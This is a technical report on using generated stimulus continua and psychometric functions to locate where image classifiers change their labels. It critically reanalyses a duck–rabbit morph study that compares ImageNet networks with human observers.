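# Using generated stimulus continua to map where neural network decisions change

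## What does it mean to find the point where a network changes its decision?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers can study one by showing it a series of pictures that changes in small steps from one category to another, and recording where the label changes. The method comes from psychophysics, the branch of experimental psychology that relates controlled changes in a stimulus to an observer's answers. The pictures often come from a generator, which is a model or rendering program with adjustable settings.

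Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, built a series of this sort between a duck and a rabbit. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text prompts and represents each prompt as a long list of numbers called an embedding. They mixed the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" in a proportion a, where a = 0 gives a duck and a = 1 gives a rabbit. At each of five values of a (0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7), they made ten pictures for each of six guidance scales, 300 in all. The guidance scale sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. The answers of ResNet-50, a standard classifier that learned its 1,000 labels from the ImageNet photo collection, shifted from duck to rabbit as a increased. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the two answers were equally likely at about a = 0.42, slightly closer to the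 duck than an even mixture.

Reading that 0.42 correctly takes a few definitions.

### Scores, answers and the boundary

For an input x, a classifier computes one score per class, f_1(x), f_2(x) and so on. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which researchers treat as probabilities. The chosen answer is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the chosen answer changes from one class to another, and for two classes A and B it consists of the inputs where

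f_A(x) = f_B(x) = the highest of all the scores.

*Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines the decision boundary as the points where classes tie for the highest score. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, point out that a tie between two lower-scoring classes is not an active boundary. If a picture scores equally as "duck" and "rabbit" but higher as "bonnet", the classifier returns "bonnet", and a small change toward duck or rabbit does not alter that answer.

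In the duck–rabbit series, people did a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, picking one of two answers on every trial, whereas ResNet-50 has a thousand answers available. To compare them, Hu and colleagues averaged the softmax probabilities over two duck labels and over three rabbit labels, then divided the rabbit average by the sum of both averages. The result, p_rabbit, leaves out the other 995 labels. The 0.42 therefore marks a tie between duck and rabbit only, and some of the pictures near it may not lie near any boundary of the full classifier. The averaging also shifts p_rabbit slightly toward duck, so it cannot explain the lean toward rabbit that they found. If a network splits its probability equally between the rabbit labels and the duck labels, p_rabbit is 0.4, because the rabbit half is spread over three labels and the duck half over two.

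### A curve that crosses a surface

Write g for the generator and z for its settings. A stimulus continuum is then an ordered series of stimuli

x(a) = g(z(a)),

which the experimenter produces by changing one setting, a, in small steps. When the series runs from one category to another it is a morph. In the duck–rabbit case z(a) is the mixed embedding; other generators offer other settings to turn.

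An image of 32 by 32 colour pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and so a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In that space the decision boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer, and the continuum is a curve. The experiment looks for the place where the curve passes through the surface, which means solving

h(a) = f_B(g(z(a))) − f_A(g(z(a))) = 0

for a, provided no third class scores higher there. The network f never appears without the generator g inside it. A different generator draws a different curve between duck and rabbit, and that curve will in general meet the same surface at a different step. How abruptly the answer changes is also a joint property. By the chain rule,

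h′(a) = ∇(f_B − f_A)(x(a)) · x′(a),

where the gradient on the left of the dot belongs to the network and x′(a), the rate at which the picture itself changes, belongs to the generator. If a generator makes nearly all of its visible change between a = 0.40 and a = 0.45, almost any competent classifier will flip there, and flip sharply.

The direction of the curve matters as much as its speed. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. For each image, they searched for the direction in which the boundary was closest, then for the next closest direction at right angles to it, and so on. They also drew random directions between these and found the boundary along each by binary search, halving the interval in which the label changed until it was small. The boundary stayed close to the image across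 large subspaces, and its distance grew only slowly as they added directions. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes became visible only after about the fiftieth direction. A picture of a duck can therefore be very near the boundary in dozens of directions where nobody would notice the change, yet far from it along the path to a rabbit. The 0.42 gives the boundary's position along one such path, so it can't be used to estimate how close the boundary comes to the duck in other directions.

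### Reading a psychometric function

Binary search is enough when there is one curve and one crossing. Experimenters usually want a statement about many pictures per step, and for that they fit a psychometric function, a curve that gives the probability of one answer at each step of a continuum. Hu and colleagues used

P(rabbit at a) = λ + (1 − 2λ) / (1 + exp(−β(a − PSE))).

The point of subjective equality (PSE) is the step at which the two answers are equally likely. Sensitivity is the slope of the curve at the PSE, here (1 − 2λ)β/4. λ is the error rate at the extremes. However rabbit-like the picture becomes, a fraction λ of answers remains "duck", and the same fraction is "rabbit" at the other end. Many experimenters allow a different rate at each end. The curve's midpoint then no longer falls exactly at 50%, so comparing PSEs requires checking whether each paper reports the midpoint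 or the 50% point.

The table below holds invented answers from a classifier that received 20 different pictures at each of five steps.

| Step a | Pictures | "Rabbit" answers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| 0.7 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

The share rises from 20% at 0.4 to 80% at 0.5, so a straight line between those points has a slope of 6 and crosses 50% at 0.45, which gives the PSE. A logistic curve with PSE = 0.45, β = 30 and λ = 0.05 passes within two percentage points of every row. Its slope at the PSE is 6.75, a little steeper than the straight line because the curve is steepest in the middle. With twenty pictures per row, the standard error is about nine percentage points on the 20% and 80% rows, which translates to roughly 0.01 on the PSE.

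The last two rows call for more caution. The share stops at 95%, and the missing 5% might reflect a true error rate or one odd picture. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* restricts the word "lapse" to errors that remain at the flat end of the curve, because errors on the easiest stimuli tested can also come from low sensitivity or from a range of steps that is too short. An S-shaped fit also assumes that the answer changes only once. A path through a high-dimensional space can cross the boundary several times, and a smooth fit would hide the extra crossings.

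### Where the probabilities come from

A trained classifier normally returns the same scores every time it receives the same image. With only one image per step, every share in the table would therefore be 0% or 100%, and the slope would have no useful meaning. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022) likewise argue in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks* that a shallow slope can appear only if a listener answers the same sound differently on different occasions. People's answers vary this way without prompting, but the experimenter has to introduce the variation when testing a deterministic network.

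One way is to vary the seed, the random starting value that determines which image a generator produces. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), which tested how finely a model could tell apart graphics showing different correlations, set up 100 virtual participants and gave each a set of stimuli from new seeds. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) likewise sampled its filtered-noise images widely, to keep the quirks of single stimuli out of the fitted curve. If each seed gives its own curve from duck to rabbit, with one crossing, then the probability of a "rabbit" answer at step a is the share of seeds whose crossing lies below a. The PSE is the median crossing, and the slope reflects how tightly the crossings cluster.

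The other way is to sample the answers. Hu and colleagues drew each answer at random using p_rabbit, so an image with p_rabbit = 0.6 gave "rabbit" with probability 0.6. They drew one answer per image to make one simulated participant and repeated this 19 times to match their 19 human participants. With this method, the slope depends on both where the images lie and how confident the softmax output is. Halving all of a network's scores before the softmax would leave the top label of every image unchanged, but the sampled answers would become more mixed and the curve shallower.

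Apfelbaum and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in people. If a sound seems 60% like /b/, a listener may answer /b/ every time or on 60% of trials. The first strategy produces a steep curve and the second a shallow one, though the listener hears the same thing. Apfelbaum and colleagues consider two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) tasks uncontroversial for detecting that a boundary has moved, but consider the slope ambiguous. It seems right to interpret networks' response curves the same way.

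The published numbers are another reason to rely on the PSE rather than the slope. ResNet-50's slope at a guidance scale of 7.5 is reported as 7.92, which is above its own interval (5.74 to 7.40), and several other slopes have the same problem. The PSE lies within its interval, about 0.41 to 0.43. But that interval is probably too narrow to apply to new images, because all 19 simulated participants received the same 300 images and differ only in their random draws.

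### From speech sounds to classifiers

Psychologists used continua of this kind long before there were networks to test. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, trace this work back to Liberman and colleagues, who in 1957 synthesised a series of speech sounds from /ba/ to /da/ by varying the glide of one resonance of the voice in even steps. Listeners' labels changed abruptly along the series, and listeners told two sounds apart better when the sounds fell on opposite sides of the change. Psychologists named this combination categorical perception. *Discrimination of speech and non-speech sounds following theta-burst stimulation* reports a human PSE from a later experiment, in which 23 participants placed the boundary on a "ba"–"da" continuum at 43% "da" on average.

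Later studies used faces. Beale and Keil (1995), in *Categorical effects in the perception of faces*, morphed one familiar face into another, such as Kennedy into Clinton, and found that people were best at telling two faces apart when the pair straddled the apparent boundary. *Categorical perception of morphed facial expressions*, by Calder, Young and colleagues, extended earlier work on line drawings to photographic-quality morphs between expressions, such as happiness and sadness.

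In face research, too, a measured boundary can reflect both the observer and the stimuli. In *How familiarity warps representation in the face space*, participants judged morphs between a familiar and a less familiar face. The boundary moved toward the familiar face, so people more often called the 50% mixture the less familiar person. That shift comes from the observer, since familiarity depends on who is looking. In *Face familiarity, distinctiveness, and categorical perception*, Angeli, Davidoff and Valentine explored the possibility that the stimuli are responsible, because a distinctive face at one end of a morph can by itself produce something resembling categorical perception. An identification curve alone does not separate the two explanations. The theory of categorical perception has lost support, as the title of McMurray's *The myth of categorical perception* (2022) indicates, and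 according to much recent work, listeners keep fine detail within a category. The continuum is still useful for locating a boundary whether or not perception is categorical.

Simulations of categorical perception in small artificial networks date from the 1970s. RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer (2016) made an early application to modern image classifiers in *PsyPhy*. They mostly used what this report calls a nuisance continuum, along which a disturbance such as blur or rotation grows while the correct label stays the same. For each class, they first searched for the view that gave the network its highest score, so that any disturbance could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. They then plotted accuracy across classes at each level of disturbance. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested deep networks on morphs and measured their internal activity. Neighbouring steps produced more widely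 separated activity near the category boundary than far from it, and the effect grew with the depth of the layer. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, argued more generally for testing deep networks the way laboratories test human participants, with richer measures than accuracy.

Liang and Acuna (2019), in *Artificial mental phenomena*, proposed psychophysics as a way to detect social biases in AI models. One of their cases is simple enough to solve by hand. A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, with related words pointing in similar directions. They mixed a female word c1 and a male word c2 in proportions 1 − α and α, added an occupation w such as "electrician", and scored each of the two answers by its similarity to the whole. Setting their two scores equal gives

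PSE = 1/2 + [sim(w, c1) − sim(w, c2)] / [2(1 − sim(c1, c2))].

A PSE above 1/2 means the occupation leans female, so it takes more of the male word to balance it. But the denominator depends only on the two gender words. With an invented lean of 0.04, the PSE is 0.60 if the similarity between those words is 0.8, and 0.55 if it is 0.6. The apparent strength of the bias therefore depends partly on the endpoints, even in a model with no image generator.

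### Five tests of a reliable map

An S-shaped curve with a good fit is weak evidence that anyone has mapped a network's boundary. Five tests ask for more.

1. Repeatability. A second run should give the same PSE within its stated error. For a deterministic network the second run needs new seeds, because the old images would return the old scores exactly.
2. Precision of location. The interval around the PSE should be narrow compared with the differences that matter, and should include the variation between pictures as well as any sampling of answers.
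3. Validity of the stimuli. Pictures near the crossing should still show an animal that a person could take for a duck, a rabbit or a mixture of them. If the generator has produced a smear, the change of label there has little to do with ducks and rabbits.
4. Agreement across generators. A second generator, with its own route between the same categories, should lead to the same conclusion about the network, though not necessarily to the same number. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the shift toward rabbit comes from how the classifiers learned or from the statistics of the generated images, and one generator cannot settle that.
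5. Prediction of behaviour on real inputs. If ResNet-50 really leans toward rabbit when the evidence is mixed, it should call hard photographs of ducks "rabbit" more often than it makes the opposite mistake.

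## How are stimulus continua made, and what do their steps measure?

A PSE is a position on a scale set by the method used to generate the images. In the duck–rabbit series, 0.42 is the share of "rabbit" in the prompt embedding, which may not match the share of rabbit in the image. The size of the difference depends on how the series is made.

### Five constructions

The simplest construction averages two pictures pixel by pixel:

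x(a) = (1 − a)x_A + a x_B.

Equal steps in a then change the pixel values by equal amounts, and the images contain only what was in the two originals. But the middle images show a half-transparent duck over a half-transparent rabbit. Such pictures are rare in classifiers' training data, so a change of label among them is hard to interpret.

Landmark morphing aligns the parts of two images before blending them. *Detecting Morphing Attacks through Face Geometry Features* describes the steps for two faces. Software finds landmarks in both photographs, averages their positions and joins the averaged points into triangles. It then warps each photograph to match the averaged landmarks and blends the two results. A person may retouch the artifacts. For a continuum, the weight of the second face runs from 0 to 1. *How familiarity warps representation in the face space* used about 150 points per face.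 The method keeps pose and framing nearly constant, and the middle image can pass for a photograph of a third person if both people face the camera and look fairly alike. Any feature without a counterpart in the other picture still appears as a faint overlay. This limits the method for morphing a duck into a rabbit, because the tip of the bill has no clear matching point on the rabbit.

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps, while the prompt steers each step. This leaves two settings to interpolate, the starting noise and the prompt embedding. For the noise, experimenters usually follow an arc:

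z(a) = [sin((1 − a)θ) z_A + sin(aθ) z_B] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the two noise vectors. A straight line would be a poor choice, because its halfway point is only about 0.71 times as long as either end, and the model did not learn from noise that weak. *Latent Space Diffusion Models of Cryo-EM Structures* (2022), which concerns generators of molecular structures, describes a related problem. A straight line in latent space can pass through empty regions and produce artifacts.

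The prompt determines what noise interpolation keeps constant. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (Pettini, Bogler and colleagues, 2024) used detailed prompts, such as one for a colourful fish in a coral reef. Every image in that series shows a fish in a reef, though the fish, the coral and the light may differ. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that named no subject, so the noise alone determined whether the image showed a mountain or a lion.

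An experimenter can instead change the category deliberately by interpolating the prompt embedding. Even with the same seed at every step, pose, background and the number of animals may change. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) examined the middle images. They mixed 1,000 random pairs of nouns in Stable Diffusion 1.4, made ten images per pair, and used an automatic image–text match to decide which nouns each image showed. At an even mixture, 62% of the pairs gave at least two images that showed both concepts. Some of these images placed both concepts in one scene, such as a calf in a cave, and others gave one concept the texture of the other, as in an armoured spider.

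For another 24% of the pairs, each concept appeared in at least two of the ten images, but fewer than two images showed both. With "candle" and "pool", for instance, some seeds gave a candle and others a pool. This matters for anyone who fits a psychometric function. If half the seeds give a clear duck and half a clear rabbit, the classifier's 50% records how often the generator drew each animal, and almost any competent classifier would produce the same PSE. (The automatic match used CLIP, the model that also supplies Stable Diffusion's text embeddings, so human judges might count differently.)

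A rendering program gives the tightest control, because each picture is a known function of a few numbers. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) describes code that draws 25 illusions from settings such as size, line width, orientation and, for the Müller-Lyer figure, the length and angle of the fins. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* varied contrast in 160 equally spaced values from 0 to 0.8 and kept mean luminance constant. A 3D model extends this control to solid objects. It stores shape, surface, light source and camera separately, so an experimenter can lengthen an animal's snout without changing the light source. Images in the middle of the continuum are as sharp as those at the ends. But a longer snout also casts a longer shadow and hides more of the background, and a morph between two animals again needs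 matching points on both. LoRA sliders, which are small trained additions to a diffusion model, offer similar graded control over photorealistic pictures.

### Uneven steps

Pixel blending is the only method in which equal steps in the setting produce equal changes in the image, and those changes are equal only in pixel values. In Matsuhira and colleagues' noun experiment, the share of pairs in which a concept appeared in at least two images was 31% when the concept made up 0.2 of the mixture, 41% at 0.3, 71% at 0.4 and 95% at 0.5. The share rose by 10 percentage points between 0.2 and 0.3 but by 30 between 0.3 and 0.4.

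Smaller steps do not always prevent jumps. Pettini and colleagues still saw occasional jumps when they divided a series into 1,000 steps. Lobashev and colleagues generated 60,000 images from each of three flat slices through the noise space of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model. Near some borders, changing the setting by about 0.00001 switched the picture from a mountain to a lion. Magnifying the border revealed similar patterns down to the limit of the computer's numerical precision. A series that crosses such a border has no intermediate images.

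Where the change is merely uneven, the experimenter can choose the settings to compensate. *IMPUS* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) morphed between real photographs by interpolating noise and embedding together. It then searched by repeated halving for values of a at which neighbouring images were equally far apart in LPIPS, a measure of image distance that compares a trained network's internal activity for two pictures. The
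generator was also fine-tuned on the two photographs to make the series more direct. For pairs of churches, fine-tuning shortened the total LPIPS distance from 1.94 to 1.79 but made the steps at evenly spaced settings less even, raising the paper's measure of roughness from 663 to 1,691.

### What survives a relabelling

Suppose that the steps of one continuum get new labels b = φ(a), where φ is smooth and always increasing. The pictures stay the same and so do the answers to them. If P(a) is the old psychometric function, the new one is Q(b) = P(φ⁻¹(b)), and two consequences follow:

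- the new PSE is φ(PSE);
- the new slope at the PSE is the old slope divided by φ′(PSE).

Because φ is increasing, PSE₁ < PSE₂ implies φ(PSE₁) < φ(PSE₂), so φ preserves the order of two observers' PSEs. The gap between them becomes φ(PSE₂) − φ(PSE₁), which can be almost any size. Each observer's slope changes by a factor that depends on where the PSE lies, so φ can change which observer appears more sensitive. If two observers have the same PSE, their slopes change by the same factor and keep their ratio. φ also doesn't preserve a PSE's distance from the midpoint, since φ(0.5) need not be 0.5.

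Rescaling a continuum can change which observer appears biased, even when everyone's answers stay the same. For example, a network might have a PSE of 0.43 and a group of people a PSE of 0.49, on a scale from duck to rabbit. Measured from 0.5, both lean toward "rabbit", the network by 0.07 and the people by only 0.01. But if the picture that looks halfway between the two animals is at 0.43, the scale needs correcting. The simplest correction stretches the part below 0.43 to fill the lower half of the scale and squeezes the rest into the upper half. The network's PSE is then 0.50, which indicates no bias, while the people's is 0.55, which indicates a lean toward "duck".

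Knowing the midpoint does not determine the size of the gap. If much of the generator's visible change occurs just above 0.43, the correct label for 0.49 might be 0.80, and the gap would grow from 0.06 to 0.30. If the scale stretches fivefold at 0.49, a slope of 6 there becomes 1.2, compared with 6.8 under the simpler correction. The order is the same under all three scales, and this range contains pictures that the network mostly calls "rabbit" and people mostly call "duck". Hu and colleagues measure bias from 0.5 in their duck–rabbit series, but note that boundaries need not fall at the midpoint of the embedding mixture.

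The argument holds only if both observers judge the same pictures. A PSE from a duck–rabbit series and one from an elephant–rabbit series share no scale, so comparing them means little. The steps can also be unevenly spaced in a different way for each seed. If the network's PSE comes before the people's on every seed, no relabelling of the steps, even a different one for each seed, can reverse the order of the medians, but such a relabelling could reverse it if the order holds only on average.

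### Two routes, one boundary

A second construction between the same endpoints passes through different pictures, rather than just relabelling the same ones. In a two-dimensional example, let u run from a duck's outline (0) to a rabbit's (1), and v from feathers (0) to fur (1). Suppose a classifier gives the surface three times the weight of the outline and answers "rabbit" when u + 3v > 2. In the sketch, D is the duck, R is the rabbit, the dots mark the boundary, and each x marks where a continuum crosses it.

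```
 v (fur)
 1.0  +-------------------R
      |                 / |
      |               /   |
      x             /     |
      | . . .     /       |
 0.5  |       . x .       |
      |       /     . . . |
      |     /             x
      |   /               |
      | /                 |
 0.0  D-------------------+
      0.0               1.0   u (outline)
```

A generator that changes both properties together follows the diagonal and crosses the classifier's decision boundary at a = 0.50. One that first turns feathers into fur goes up the left side, then along the top, and crosses at 0.33. One that first changes the outline crosses at 0.67. The classifier and both endpoints are the same in all three cases.

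A route that doesn't move steadily from one end to the other can cross the decision boundary more than once. If fur appears early (u = 0.2, v = 0.8), fades (0.6, 0.3) and returns (1, 1), the sum u + 3v rises from 0 to 2.6, falls to 1.5 and rises to 4, and the network's answer changes three times.

Real generators can produce continua in many ways. *Facial feature representations in visual working memory* describes morphs in which eyes, nose, mouth and four other features each moved by a separate random amount from one face toward another. In *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Olearo, Longari and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of combining two prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4: mixing the embeddings, switching prompts partway through the removal of noise, alternating prompts at every step, and giving different prompts to different parts of the network. In a study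 with 100 participants and 22 pairs of concepts, no method was best in every case, and the results varied with the seed and the order of the prompts.

A straight path between two images can cross a classifier's decision boundaries unexpectedly. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) followed lines of pixel blends between correctly classified ship images and found that 11% of the lines left the class "ship". *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) shows a line between two images with the same label that passes through four other classes, although a bent path between them stays within their class. In a lion-to-eagle morph by Yang and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored "prairie fowl" highest for an image that looks like an eagle.

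An extra crossing may not mean that a class is split into separate regions. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, took 1,000 sets of four same-label images for each of six ImageNet classifiers and joined each set into a loop that stayed inside the class. They then tried to fill each loop with a surface of images that also kept the label. A plain blend of the four corner images succeeded in only 6.5% to 41.5% of cases, depending on the classifier (15.9% for ResNet-50). After they bent the surface where it left the class, they could fill all 6,000 loops at the resolution they tested. In these classifiers, simple routes between images of the same class often leave the class and return, but a better route can usually avoid this.

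A classifier's last layer computes each score as a weighted sum of the activity in the layer below. Along a straight line in that activity space, the difference between two scores therefore changes linearly and reaches zero at most once. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023) proves this in terms of decision regions, each of which a straight line can enter only once. Generated continua do not follow straight lines in that space, and all of their curvature there arises in the layers between the image and the last layer.

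### Calibrating the steps

Pettini and colleagues did the most thorough calibration of a generated series for human eyes. For each of 108 scenes, they made 60 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor of the model in the duck–rabbit study, and picked two that were typical and alike. They interpolated 200 images between the two and kept ten whose LPIPS distance from the starting image grew in roughly equal amounts. (That is weaker than equal steps between neighbours, since two images can lie equally far from the start and still differ from each other.)

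Then 1,113 people judged triplets, choosing which of two images was more like a third. Each person answered 144 triplets for each of two scenes, and each scene had at least 20 judges. The researchers used these answers to compute each image's position on a line. The human order agreed fairly well with the LPIPS order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but in 95 of the 108 scenes (88%) at least one image had a different place in the two orders. Some of those differences are noise among near-identical images. The scale mispredicted 28% of the triplet answers from people whose answers were not used to build it. Guessing would mispredict half.

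If people perceive the pictures in a different order from that of the setting, the φ in the relabelling argument is no longer increasing, and relabelling may change even the order of two PSEs. The standard method for turning such judgements into a scale is maximum likelihood difference scaling. As *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) explains, it assumes that a physically larger stimulus is also perceptually larger, and then finds the spacing that makes people's comparisons of differences most probable. For one scene, a rocky outcrop on a moor, this method mispredicted 48% of the triplets, against 30% for a method without the assumption. A scene like that probably has no usable one-dimensional scale in the original order.

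Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Mapping the representational geometry of subjective face identity discrimination*, asked instead whether one formula could serve for many continua. They used Arc2Face, a diffusion model that draws a photorealistic face from a compact numerical code for identity. They generated lines of morphs outward from 240 reference faces, and 40 participants judged whether pairs of faces along a line showed the same person. The angle between two faces' identity codes accounted for 76% of the explainable variance in the judgments (the variance left after allowing for noise). Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Arc2Morph*, found that morphs made with Arc2Face threaten face recognition systems about as much as landmark morphs do.

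The angle is therefore a good first scale for these faces, and far better than an arbitrary setting. But the threshold for seeing a different person varied with the reference face and the direction of change, so a 10-degree step does not always produce the same perceptual difference. People also differed in ways that a general tendency to answer "same" could not explain, so no single human scale fits every observer. The task also measured when two faces stop looking like one person, which differs from the PSE between two named categories.

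### Is human perception the right scale for a network?

Whether to calibrate a continuum's steps to human judgements depends on the claim. Human calibration is useful for showing that a network changes its answer while people still see mostly duck, because that claim requires knowing what people see. It is less suited to showing that a network is biased. If the experimenter puts 0.5 where people's answers are evenly split, people are unbiased by definition and every network with a different boundary counts as biased. Similarity judgements avoid this circularity, because the picture that looks equally far from both ends may not be the one that people call "duck" half the time, but they still define the midpoint by human vision.

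The network inside LPIPS learned from photographs, much as the classifiers under test did, so a scale built from its features may suit a related classifier better than an unrelated one. LPIPS also does not always match human judgments of similarity. *Seeing Eye to AI?* (2025) found that, for simple chart symbols, deep-feature distances such as LPIPS do not capture the similarity people see between a shape and its rotated copy.

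The network could also supply its own scale. For an observer with noisy responses, Fisher information measures how well those responses separate two neighbouring stimuli. As *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) describes for populations of neurons, using it as a measure of distance stretches the stimulus space wherever neighbours are easier to tell apart. Along a single continuum, the distance from the start to step a is

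s(a) = ∫₀ᵃ √J(t) dt,

where J is the Fisher information. Applied to a classifier, this would make equal steps equally distinguishable to the classifier itself. But a deterministic network has no response noise, so the experimenter has to assume some, and the scale inherits the assumption. It also makes the network's sensitivity to small changes uniform by construction, so it cannot then serve to measure where that sensitivity is high. And each network would have its own ruler, which rules out comparing their PSEs as numbers. For comparing several networks on one continuum, the raw setting is good enough, as long as the conclusion rests on the order of the PSEs and the experimenter publishes the pictures at each crossing.

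## Do networks and people change their answer at the same point?

On the duck–rabbit series, all eight classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested changed from "duck" to "rabbit" earlier than people did, at every guidance scale. The classifiers and the people judged the same 300 pictures, so relabelling the five mixing levels could change the size of the gap but not its direction. It is less clear that the gap is a property of the networks.

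### Two pairs of animals

Twenty people from a university took part in the duck–rabbit experiment, and Hu and colleagues excluded one for unrealistic answers. Each picture appeared for half a second, and participants then chose "duck" or "rabbit" as quickly and accurately as possible. They worked on their own devices, including phones. Everyone judged each picture once. Each guidance scale had its own psychometric function, so each curve for a person is based on about 50 answers, ten per mixing level.

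The guidance scale is a setting of the generator. Each time Stable Diffusion removes some noise, it estimates the noise in the picture twice, once with the prompt (e_p) and once without it (e_0). It then uses

e = e_0 + s(e_p − e_0),

where s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 the result is simply the estimate with the prompt. At s = 7.5 the difference that the prompt makes is 7.5 times as large, so the picture follows the prompt more closely and usually varies less from seed to seed. The experiment used scales of 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15.

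Besides ResNet-50, the classifiers were ConvNeXt-Base, DenseNet-121, MobileNetV3-L, EfficientNet-B0, AlexNet (the oldest), ViT-B/16 (a transformer) and CORnet-S (modeled on the brain's visual system). All eight had learned ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

Hu and colleagues then repeated everything with an elephant instead of the duck, using 300 new pictures and 20 different people. The table gives the PSEs for both pairs on a scale from 0 (the other animal) to 1 (the rabbit).

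| Guidance scale | Duck–rabbit: people | Duck–rabbit: classifiers | Elephant–rabbit: people | Elephant–rabbit: classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.494 | 0.362–0.427 | 0.526 | 0.491–0.531 |
| 5 | 0.478 | 0.389–0.431 | 0.494 | 0.465–0.512 |
| 7.5 | 0.480 | 0.399–0.455 | 0.501 | 0.461–0.523 |
| 10 | 0.469 | 0.410–0.441 | 0.494 | 0.465–0.527 |
| 12.5 | 0.489 | 0.426–0.455 | 0.481 | 0.439–0.529 |
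| 15 | 0.485 | 0.430–0.464 | 0.513 | 0.446–0.506 |

In the duck–rabbit series, people's PSEs were 0.006 to 0.031 below the midpoint of 0.5, and the classifiers' were 0.036 to 0.138 below it. A PSE below 0.5 is nearer the duck end, so the observer switches to "rabbit" while the prompt still contains more duck than rabbit. At a guidance scale of 7.5, ResNet-50 chose "duck" and "rabbit" equally often at 0.42. A person with the average human PSE and slope would answer "rabbit" for about one in five pictures at that step.

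The measured gap between networks and people depends heavily on the generator's guidance scale. The average classifier's PSE was 0.096 below people's at a scale of 2.5 and 0.046 below at 15, although the networks were the same at both scales.

The elephant–rabbit result is weaker. In 42 of the 48 comparisons (eight classifiers at six guidance scales), the classifier again switched to "rabbit" before people did, but the gaps were smaller and many were within the margin of error. AlexNet leaned toward "elephant" at every scale. Hu and colleagues summarise both experiments as showing that people were less biased than classifiers relative to the midpoint (0.5). That doesn't hold at a guidance scale of 2.5 in the elephant–rabbit series, where people were farther from the midpoint than seven of the eight classifiers.

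Both pairs also include a rabbit, so the lean might come from how Stable Diffusion draws rabbits or how ImageNet networks recognise them. A duck–elephant series would help test this.

The convolutional networks and the transformer had similar boundaries, and CORnet-S was no closer to people than the others. This makes architecture an unlikely cause. But the eight classifiers learned the same labels and classified the same pictures, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than eight independent results would be.

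### How much of the gap belongs to the networks?

The choice of labels could introduce error. Hu and colleagues averaged the probabilities for two duck labels (drake and red-breasted merganser) and three rabbit labels (wood rabbit, hare and Angora rabbit), which has little effect. Adding the probabilities instead would lower ResNet-50's PSE by about 0.01 and widen the gap.

The omitted labels could matter more. A drake is a male duck, and ImageNet has a separate label for geese. Suppose a network gives an ambiguous picture a total probability of 0.30 on the three rabbit labels, 0.10 on the two duck labels and 0.20 on "goose". It has divided its probability evenly between rabbits and waterfowl, but the average is 0.10 for the rabbit labels and 0.05 for the duck labels, so p_rabbit is 0.67. The elephant set similarly omits the ImageNet label "tusker". Estimating the size of this effect requires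 knowing how much probability fell outside the chosen labels at each step.

The simulated answers raise a different problem, because they make a network's slope depend on the confidence of its softmax output. Hu and colleagues report that classifiers were generally more sensitive than people. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the classifiers' slopes were between 7.09 and 8.54, compared with 6.37 for people. Confidence alone could produce a difference of that size, so it is hard to tell what the comparison shows about perception.

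A network's confidence can also move the PSE. For example, six of the ten pictures at one step might have p_rabbit = 0.45 and the other four p_rabbit = 0.95. The network would favour "duck" for six of the ten, so counting its preferred answers would put this step on the duck side of the PSE. Drawing answers at random according to its probabilities would give "rabbit" 65% of the time on average, which would put the same step on the rabbit side. Counting preferred answers for the 300 mixed pictures would show whether the gap between networks and people remains.

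The reported intervals for sensitivity are not usable. Of the 54 estimates in the duck–rabbit series (people and eight classifiers at six scales), 43 lie above their own 95% intervals and none lie below. The estimates and the intervals probably come from different calculations. The intervals for the PSEs are more believable, but they don't account for variation from the choice of pictures. For a curve as steep as ResNet-50's, with ten pictures per step, a new set of seeds might move the PSE by about 0.02 in either direction. The gap between people's and networks' PSEs should be somewhat more stable, because both judge the same pictures and some of the variation cancels.

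Hu and colleagues also measured how far the curves were from the data, using a statistic called deviance. They accepted values below 5.99, and only AlexNet at a guidance scale of 15 exceeded this, in both series. But 5.99 is the limit for a single curve, and the reported values are averages over 19 or 20 curves. Sampling noise alone would give an average near 2. For people in the duck–rabbit series, the averages ran from 1.98 to 3.19, so the smooth curves miss some of the pattern in their answers. Perhaps the ten pictures at some steps looked more like ducks, or more like rabbits, than their place in the series would suggest.

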